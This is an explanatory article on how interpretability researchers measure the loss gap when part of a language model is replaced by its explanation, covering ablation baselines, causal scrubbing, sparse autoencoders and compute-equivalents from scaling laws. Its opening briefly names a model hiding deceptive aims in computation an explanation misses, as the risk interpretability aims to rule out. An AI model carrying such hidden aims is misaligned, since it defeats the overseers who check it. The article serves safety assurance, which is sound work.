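# How small the unexplained share of a language model's loss must be before interpretability can vouch for the model

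## Replacing part of a network with its explanation and measuring the loss

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers choose its design and training process but don't write its internal procedures by hand. Training sets the network's numerical parameters, often billions of them, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those parameters compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Checking matters because plausible explanations of a network are easy to produce and have often turned out to be false.

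Researchers can test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part's output with the output the explanation implies, then measuring how much worse the network predicts text. Its predictions nearly always get somewhat worse, and at least some of the worsening usually comes from computation that the explanation missed or got wrong. Vouching for a model means giving evidence strong enough to support a stated claim that it lacks a dangerous property, such as hidden deceptive aims. This is difficult with an incomplete explanation, because a mechanism for deception could be in the part of the computation it leaves out. How small must the worsening be before researchers can use the explanation to vouch for the model?

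*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023 between Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, discusses how much of a language model's loss an explanation must account for. Greenblatt argued for about 99 percent, and Nanda doubted that anyone needs so much.

### What the loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The cost at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that went to the token which actually came next, and the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats. A token with probability 0.01 costs 4.6 nats, and one that the model was certain of costs nothing. Cross-entropy loss is the average of these costs over a long text of $N$ tokens:

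$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured a loss of 3.19 nats per token for Pythia-160M, a small open model. Raising $e$ to that power gives the perplexity, about 24, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

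Developers use the same quantity to track their most capable systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of text, and proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for developers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss covers only this first stage of training. It does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that turns a raw predictor into an assistant.

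A difference of a few hundredths of a nat in loss can matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year after that. These figures are for code, and loss on code is not directly comparable with loss on ordinary prose.

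### The substitution test

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position to which every block adds its output after reading the current total. The three natural places to intervene in a layer are therefore the attention block's output, the MLP's output, and the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all three on models from the Qwen3 family.

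The test then goes as follows.

1. Run the original model on text held out from training and record its loss.
2. Run it again on the same text up to the chosen place, and compute the values that should appear there if the explanation is right.
3. Overwrite the real values with the computed ones, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Record the loss of the resulting predictions and subtract the original loss.

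The result is the residual loss gap:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.00 nats per token and the altered one 3.10. The gap of 0.10 means that the altered model typically gives the correct token about 10 percent less probability. He and colleagues call this gap "Delta LM loss", Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call it "delta cross-entropy", and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call it "splice cost". Many papers, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also convert it into a percentage called "loss recovered" by comparing it with the increase in loss from a much cruder replacement.

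This test runs the later layers because comparing the inserted numbers directly with the real ones can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of several models, a few enormous values put between 70 and 99.9 percent of the residual stream's variance along one direction. A replacement that gets this direction right scores very well on variance whatever else it gets wrong. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, their replacement reproduced 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. The loss can also improve when the share of variance reproduced barely changes, as generally happened when He and colleagues let their replacement use more dictionary entries at a time.

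The loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, so Gao and colleagues also compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities before and after the substitution. The gap in loss is also an average, so it can hide large errors on a few tokens. A gap of 0.01 nats could mean an increase of 0.01 nats on every token, or of 10 nats on one token in a thousand and none on the rest. Paulo and Belrose found some of this unevenness in their experiment, and reported medians because the changes in loss were heavy-tailed.

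A gap measured on one kind of text is also weak evidence about behaviour that appears mostly in another kind. He and colleagues measured the gap in instruction-tuned models on educational web pages, where a model has little reason to refuse a request. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat text had one.

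### A sparse autoencoder in the residual stream

The most common replacement is the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs are designed to address the problem that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. This can work as long as only a few features are active at once.

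An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ first passes through an encoder, which gives each dictionary entry a strength:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions $\mathbf{f}_i$:

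$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Gao and colleagues enforce sparsity more directly by setting all but the $k$ largest strengths to zero.

Some of the entries are easy to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds almost only to apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the model's prediction of the letter "s" worsened most, as one would expect of a feature that helps the model write "let's" and possessives.

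To run the substitution test, researchers replace $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ at every position. Gao and colleagues did this five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million entries. The test is demanding because anything the earlier layers computed has to pass through the reconstruction to reach the later ones. It is also lenient, because the layers before and after the SAE are still the original, uninterpreted network. Sharkey and colleagues stress that such a dictionary decomposes the activations entering and leaving a mechanism but does not describe the mechanism itself.

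### Ablation and causal scrubbing

An explanation also makes claims about what does not matter, and researchers test those claims by removing a component's contribution, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. Zeros and averages can push the later layers into states they never normally reach, so the damage may have little to do with the information the component carried. A resampled value is ordinary for that component but unrelated to the current text.

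Causal scrubbing uses such swaps to test a whole hypothesis, which consists of a simple diagram of a computation and a mapping from each node to a part of the network. In Redwood Research's example, each input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D combines the two answers with an "or", and part C is irrelevant.

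In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers exceed 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input should therefore work equally well on the other, so the experimenters swap it in. They can't swap B's activation, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. They can swap D's, because the "or" is true for both inputs, and they can take C's from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making every swap consistent with the hypothesis, so a single prediction can combine activations from dozens of different inputs. The hypothesis passes the test if the loss barely changes.

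Redwood Research applied this method to a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. Two hypotheses, each combining two claims about the network's mechanism, recovered 88 and 84 percent of its performance. Adding the remaining claim lowered this to 72 percent. More specific hypotheses typically score lower because they permit more swaps and so have more chances to fail. A second experiment tested induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, the textbook account of induction recovered only 35 percent. The researchers raised this to 86 percent by letting information flow along additional paths, for instance by having the model match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

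A good score does not prove that a hypothesis is correct. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can pass a hypothesis that omits an important circuit if, on the examples tested, that circuit only hurts performance. A middling score is even harder to interpret. Some months after publication, Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think he knew what "loss explained" meant.

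### Reconstructions, subgraphs and descriptions

Part of the difficulty is that researchers put quite different objects into the network and report the result on the same scale.

A sparse reconstruction is a list of active dictionary entries and their strengths. Computing it does not require knowing what the entries mean, and a tiny loss gap does not guarantee that they mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one entry at a time could reproduce every activation perfectly but would be unstructured and uninteresting.

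A subgraph, or circuit, is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers keep while ablating everything else. Recent work on circuits has concentrated on making them smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits built from the activations inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLPs' outputs. But a small circuit only shows where a computation happens. The participants in the 2023 dialogue, who disagreed about much else, agreed that a sparse subgraph is not an explanation until someone has attached meaning to its nodes and connections.

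A description is an explanation in the full sense when a person has understood it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, the usual labels on dictionary entries are weak. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of entries and then predict from each description how strongly the entry would respond to new text. For the first five entries in one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

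Paulo and Belrose measured how much the loss rises when explanations replace part of a model. They took one MLP in Pythia-160M and trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the block's output from its input, with 32,768 entries of which 32 are active at a time. Replacing the MLP with it raised the loss to roughly that of a Pythia checkpoint a quarter of the way through training. Then they removed the encoder too. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each entry, and another, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and the text and estimated how active the entry should be. When they simulated every entry this way and rescaled the estimates to a realistic distribution, the loss rose about as much as if they had deleted the block's output.

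The explanations failed mostly because they were too vague about when an entry is inactive. They correctly ruled out inactive entries about 80 percent of the time, but with 32,768 entries, that leaves about 6,500 false positives against 32 true activations. Even 99 percent accuracy would leave about ten false positives for every entry that should be active. Longer explanations and a more capable reader might do much better, so the experiment sets no limit on what descriptions can achieve. It does show that a dictionary can look readable and still fall far short of a readable account of the network. A gap measured with a sparse autoencoder in place therefore excludes any further loss from replacing its entries with descriptions a person can follow.

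## How the choice of baseline changes the percentage

To turn the residual loss gap into a percentage, researchers need a baseline, which is a bad predictor that counts as zero percent explained. The original model counts as 100 percent, and "loss recovered" is the position of the altered model between the two:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

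Researchers measure the gap $\Delta$ but choose the baseline. A worse baseline makes the denominator larger, which raises the score without any change to the explanation.

### The same gap on four scales

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats per token. Replacing one part with an explanation raises the loss to 3, and setting that part's output to zero raises it to 13. With zero ablation as the baseline, the explanation recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 percent, of the loss. Even so, the remaining gap of 1 nat means that the altered model typically gives the correct token only 37 percent of the probability the original model gave it.

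Another baseline ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. If this baseline's loss is 7 nats, the same explanation recovers (7 − 3)/(7 − 2), or 80 percent.

Some authors divide by the original loss instead. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log about small Pythia models, uses 2 minus the ratio of the replaced loss to the original loss. In the example this gives 2 − 3/2, or 50 percent. The score is 100 percent if the loss stays the same and zero if it doubles, so the formula is equivalent to using a baseline of twice the original loss. Because this baseline depends on the original loss, the same gap of 1 nat would score 75 percent if the original loss were 4. According to the log, its scores should not be compared with ones based on ablation.

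| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Gap that would score 99 percent (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13 | 91% | 0.11 |
| Equal probability for each of 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 89% | 0.09 |
| Token frequencies (assumed loss) | 7 | 80% | 0.05 |
| Twice the original loss | 4 | 50% | 0.02 |

As the last column shows, a demand for 99 percent is more than five times stricter on one of these scales than on another.

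### Ablation baselines

Zero ablation can make a model predict much worse than if it gave every token equal probability. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on Gemma-7B, a Google model with a loss of 2.54 nats on the paper's test text. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raised the loss to 30.36 nats. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so equal probabilities would give a loss of only about 12.5 nats. The zeroed model did worse because it gave high probability to wrong tokens. With this baseline, an SAE that raised the model's loss by 0.21 nats scored 99.25 percent.

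Zeroing the attention output of the same layer raised the loss by only 0.014 nats. An SAE there had a gap of 0.0076 nats and scored 46 percent. Its score was less than half the other SAE's, even though its gap was 27 times smaller. Ranking explanations of different parts of a network by this percentage can therefore put them in the wrong order.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is also an arbitrary value for a component. Mean ablation usually does less damage, but the result depends on which text the researcher averages over. Zero and mean ablation both remove the variation in a component's output. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that normally uses parts M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 is switched off. Zeroing M2 activates M3, so M2 looks unimportant. Resampling M2's output from another input leaves M3 inactive and reveals the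 damage.

Resampling has a different problem, because the inserted value carries information about the wrong text. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do harm. "Deletion" removes the component's information about the current input. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or puts them in a state that never occurred in training.

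One way to reduce spoofing is to search for the constant that increases the model's average loss least when it replaces the component's output. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. If a method draws its replacement values at random, its average loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

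They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. If the 11 percent ratio held in the worked example, the baseline would fall from 13 nats to about 3.2, and the explanation would recover 18 percent instead of 91. Ratios for single components on one narrow task may not carry over to a whole layer on ordinary text, but they show how much of a high score can come from the choice of baseline.

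Scores can also exceed 100 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues recorded a score of 127 percent at the last attention layer of Gemma-7B, because the model predicted their text better with the SAE in place than without it. Inserting the average activation at this site was alone enough to lower the loss, which they attributed to a difference between their text and Gemma's training data.

### Baselines that do not depend on the network

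A token-frequency baseline stays the same wherever researchers intervene, which makes sites easier to compare. But it gives a misleadingly high score to any replacement of a part that matters little for the average loss. Deleting the attention output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, with no explanation in its place, would score 99.7 percent against a baseline of 7 nats. With a zero-ablation baseline, the same deletion would correctly score zero.

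Another useful baseline is a dictionary that has learned less. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random starting point roughly matched the fully trained SAEs. So a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the model uses.

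KL divergence from the original model's outputs avoids some of these difficulties. If $p(v)$ is the probability the original model gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the probability after the substitution, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Unlike the loss gap, it cannot be negative, so a replacement doesn't score better if it happens to predict the text better than the original model. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether a change made the predictions worse or just different. It can also become unstable when a model puts almost all its probability on one answer. In experiments on reasoning models, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that large values could partly reflect the difficulty of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

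KL divergence and reconstruction error can also rank methods differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a small set of a model's own neurons, followed by a trained linear map, gave a lower divergence than transcoders but reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

### A score of 72 percent that loses to a constant guess

Redwood Research's test on the parenthesis network produced a respectable percentage despite a very poor loss. The original network had a loss of 0.0003 on random strings. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the strings, which made the labels unrelated to the network's answers and gave a loss of 4.30. Their full explanation had a loss of 1.22, which is 72 percent of the way from 4.30 to 0.0003.

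Only 26 percent of the strings were balanced. A predictor that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

$$-(0.26\ln 0.26 + 0.74\ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

This constant guess would score 87 percent on the researchers' scale, well above their explanation's score. If the constant guess were the baseline, the explanation would score about −113 percent.

Redwood Research used shuffled labels as its baseline, knowing that they give a higher loss than a calibrated guess. It wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, and someone with no explanation could only propose that the network's inputs and outputs are unrelated. That hypothesis has exactly the shuffled loss. Redwood also wrote that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and serves mainly to compare hypotheses.

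One of the researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported the constant guess as well, but argued that the score was still informative. The network is extremely confident, and causal scrubbing preserves that confidence, so every wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. The researcher expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's outputs, fitted to minimize the loss, would do much better than the constant guess. Another of their results supports this prediction. When they tested a hypothesis about one part of the network, the scrubbed network had a loss of 0.56, barely better than the constant guess, but it classified 87 percent of the strings correctly, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". Another participant in the discussion replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

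The reply is a good argument that the explanation captured something real about the network. But a reader might take 72 percent to mean that the explanation is an adequate substitute for the network, and the reply doesn't show that.

### One layer or all of them

The figure also depends on how much of the network researchers replace at once. If they replace all the layers instead of one, each replacement after the first receives inputs that the earlier ones have distorted.

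Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the difference in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the four MLPs. Inserting one at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats on average, depending on the settings. Inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats. Adding up the four separate increases would have given 0.52 to 0.76 nats, so the errors tended to compound.

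Training the transcoders to work together lowers their combined gap, but the result can be misleading. Transcoders trained on the distorted inputs they receive when all four are in place had a combined gap as low as 0.32 nats. When the researchers gave the same kind of transcoders clean inputs from the original model, the gap rose to between 1.6 and 2.2 nats. Transcoders trained on clean inputs went from as little as 0.18 nats to about 3 when their inputs were distorted. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. A faithful copy of each MLP would do about equally well in both tests. Their own method, which splits the network's weights into small components, had a gap of 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both tests.

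The denominator also depends on which MLPs are zeroed. In Gemma-7B, zeroing a single MLP raised the loss by 0.05 nats at layer 13 and by 23.6 nats at layer 27, and zeroing all of them would give another figure. Because the numerator and denominator both change, no fixed factor converts a single-layer percentage into a whole-network one. Single-layer results are common partly because replacing the whole network damages the model so much. Paulo and Belrose rewrote only one MLP because they expected that replacing all of them would make the model unusable.

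Even "all layers" rarely means the entire network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a replacement model in which cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, replace every MLP but leave the attention layers unchanged. To study a particular prompt, researchers also freeze the original attention patterns and add back the transcoders' error at each layer. These corrections make the output match the original by construction, so the measured loss gap would be zero no matter how poor the transcoders were.

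### Why zero ablation remains common

Zero ablation is still a standard baseline for SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses it to define loss recovered, as does *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026). Gao and colleagues gave a zero-ablation score of 98.2 percent for their largest GPT-4 dictionary, but only in a footnote. They preferred to ask how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss.

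One reader of the 2024 Gemma work guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on this scale, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. Two researchers who worked on the paper agreed that zero ablation was a poor baseline. One called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation. The other said they had kept it mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and partly because it is easier to describe than mean ablation, which requires saying where the average comes from.

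They had a reasonable defence, because their paper compared two kinds of SAE at the same places in the same models, where changing the baseline rescales every score without changing the order. The updated version also lists the raw losses, so readers can apply whatever scale they like. But vouching for a model requires knowing how good an explanation is in absolute terms. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) objects to both cross-entropy and KL divergence on the same grounds, arguing that they work well for comparing SAEs but give no absolute measure of faithfulness.

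### What to report with a percentage

For a reader to interpret a percentage, a report must state:

- the original loss and the loss with the replacement in place, in nats per token;
- the baseline's loss and how the researchers produced it, including the source of any average or resampled values;
- which parts they replaced, how many at once, and whether later replacements received clean or distorted inputs;
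- anything they copied from the original run, such as attention patterns or error corrections;
- the text they used and the number of tokens they scored.

Delisle and Tan report much of this for nine models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they list an original loss of 2.725 nats, an increase of 0.089 nats with a standard SAE in place, and 17,931 scored predictions. A reader can calculate from these figures that the SAE recovers about 98 percent against a baseline of 7 nats and about 97 percent against a baseline of twice the original loss. A zero-ablation score would require one more measurement.

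## What the last few percent of loss cost in training compute

Gao and colleagues compared the altered network with models trained on less compute, which avoided having to choose a baseline. The compute-equivalent is the share of the original training compute that would train a model with the same loss as the altered network. Calculating it requires a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so a gap in loss that looks negligible as a percentage can correspond to most of the training compute.

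### Irreducible and reducible loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the losses with this formula, in which $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

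$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because some text, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, $R$.

Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade size against data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. The best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Putting these back into the formula shows that both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

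$$R \propto C^{-a}, \qquad a = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

### From a gap to a share of compute

Suppose a model has reducible loss $R$. A second model, trained equally well with a fraction $f$ of the compute, has reducible loss $R f^{-a}$. Both have the same irreducible loss, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If the second model matches the loss of the first with an explanation in place, the residual loss gap is

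$$\Delta = R\,(f^{-a} - 1)$$

and solving for $f$ gives the compute-equivalent:

$$f = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{R}\right)^{-1/a}$$

The compute-equivalent therefore depends on the ratio of the gap to the reducible loss $R$. It is very sensitive to that ratio because $1/a$ is about 6 in the fits below. A gap of a tenth of $R$ already corresponds to losing more than 40 percent of the compute.

### The Chinchilla model as an example

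Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published coefficients are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 nats and the data term is 0.163, so $R$ is about 0.25 nats out of a total loss of 1.94. The exponent $a$ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154.

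A model trained with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would have $10^{0.154}$, or 1.42, times as much reducible loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 nats, so the other model's loss would be higher by 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.10 nats. An explanation that raised Chinchilla's loss by 0.10 nats would therefore leave it predicting text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

An explanation that leaves a gap of 0.1 nats sounds nearly perfect when the result is given as a percentage. It would recover 99 percent of the loss against a baseline 10 nats above the original model, which is roughly where zero ablation can put it. It would recover 98 percent against a baseline 5 nats above, which is closer to a token-frequency baseline.

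### Correcting the coefficients

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the published coefficients described the data badly, for two reasons. The data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical training set. The original fitting procedure had also stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed.

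The corrected coefficients are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The corrected formula implies that about 20 training tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio the researchers used to train Chinchilla. Their original formula implied about 70.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides another check by fitting the same formula to results on C4, a collection of web pages. It assumes the size and data exponents are equal. The table applies each fit to a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of data.

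| Fit | Irreducible loss (nats) | Reducible loss $R$ (nats) | Exponent $a$ | Gap from losing 90 percent of compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.69 | 0.247 | 0.154 | 0.105 |
| Original, without rounding | 1.69 | 0.227 | 0.155 | 0.097 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| C4 web pages | 1.87 | 0.155 | 0.176 | 0.078 |

The correction removes more than a third of the reducible loss, but the gap shrinks by only about a quarter because the exponent is higher. With the corrected fit, other shares of Chinchilla's compute correspond to these gaps and scores:

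| Compute-equivalent | Gap (nats) | Loss recovered, baseline 10 nats above | Loss recovered, baseline 5 nats above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003 | 99.97% | 99.94% |
| 50% | 0.021 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.080 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 0.199 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

On either scale, the last 4 percent or less of the loss accounts for 99 percent of the compute. The first row is the least certain in practice, because its gap is only 0.003 nats and Besiroglu and colleagues could read a single loss from the chart only to within about 0.01.

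These fits are to models from 2022 or earlier. Chinchilla was several times larger than any model in the original experiments, so its place on the curve is an extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best achievable loss curved when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and that projections from their smallest and largest models differed.

### Newer work on the exponent

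Recent work gives little reason to treat an exponent of 0.15 or 0.18 as fixed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The standard optimizer, AdamW, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as the paper's new one, ADANA, to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with scale. Some other optimizers also beat AdamW, but by a margin that shrank as the models got larger. The choice of optimizer can therefore change how quickly loss falls with compute. The paper also fits its loss curves with two power-law terms plus an irreducible loss, so no single exponent describes the whole range.

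The estimate also depends on whether the fit includes an irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia models against their size, once with an irreducible term and once without. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error almost ten times larger. That exponent is for model size, but the same problem can affect compute. Taking the exponent from a fit without an irreducible loss and the reducible loss from a fit with one will give the wrong answer. For instance, halving the exponent in the corrected Chinchilla example would reduce the gap from 0.080 to 0.036 nats.

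### A fixed percentage becomes laxer as models improve

As developers use more compute, $R$ shrinks, and the gap that corresponds to any given share of compute shrinks in proportion. The distance to a typical baseline hardly changes, so a fixed threshold such as 99 percent still allows about the same gap. But that gap is a growing share of what the model has learned beyond its predecessors.

A threshold of 99 percent, measured against a baseline 10 nats above the model, permits a gap of 0.10 nats. For Chinchilla, the corrected fit gives this gap a compute-equivalent of about 6 percent. Extrapolating the curve to a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute gives a reducible loss of about 0.046 nats, and the same gap would have a compute-equivalent of only 0.15 percent. An explanation could therefore pass the test and leave the larger model predicting text only slightly better than Chinchilla.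 With the original published coefficients, the compute-equivalent would fall from about 11 percent to 0.6 percent.

To keep the compute-equivalent at 10 percent, the threshold would have to rise from 99.2 percent for Chinchilla to about 99.8 percent for the larger model. A compute-equivalent of 90 percent would require a gap below 0.001 nats, or more than 99.99 percent of the loss recovered. Extending the curve this far is speculative, but the threshold would rise with model size whatever the exact coefficients, as long as the loss approaches a floor and the baseline stays fixed.

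Better training methods lower the reducible loss, $R$, just as more compute does. The irreducible loss on a fixed sample of text cannot change, so the entire recent fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed must be a fall in $R$.

### The case for compute as the unit

Gao and colleagues preferred to measure lost performance in training compute, and the largest dictionary they trained on GPT-4 shows why. It scored 98.2 percent on the zero-ablation measure, but with its reconstructions substituted in, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

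The unit also needs no deliberately bad predictor, because the comparison is with models that someone has trained or could train. It accounts for diminishing returns too. Reducing the gap from 0.20 nats to 0.18 takes a small increase in compute, while reducing it from 0.02 to zero takes a doubling, yet a loss-recovered score rises equally for both. And a threshold stated in compute tightens automatically as models improve. Researchers who compare training methods already use almost the same measure. Ferbach and colleagues, for example, judge optimizers by the ratio of the compute each needs to reach a target loss.

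### It needs a family of smaller models

The most practical objection to the compute-equivalent is that calculating it requires the losses of comparable models trained with less compute, in addition to the explanation and the original model. One of the researchers behind the Gemma SAEs objected to the measure for this reason, and a colleague who liked the idea thought it would be hard to make the scaling laws precise enough.

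Training reference models with 1, 3 and 10 percent of the original compute would add a modest 14 percent to a developer's total, and many model series already include smaller models. Gao and colleagues, for example, had a series that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Outsiders are in a worse position, because the loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published in late 2026 show progress over time, but an outsider would also need to know each model's training compute.

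The reference models must also be well trained. If researchers trained them with an optimizer that was 1.4 times more efficient and still divided by the original model's compute, a compute-equivalent of 10 percent would become about 7 percent. Using unfinished checkpoints of the original model takes less compute but tends to make the explanation look better than it is. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was designed to end there. A checkpoint with the same loss as the altered network will therefore have used more compute than a model that completed its schedule would need.

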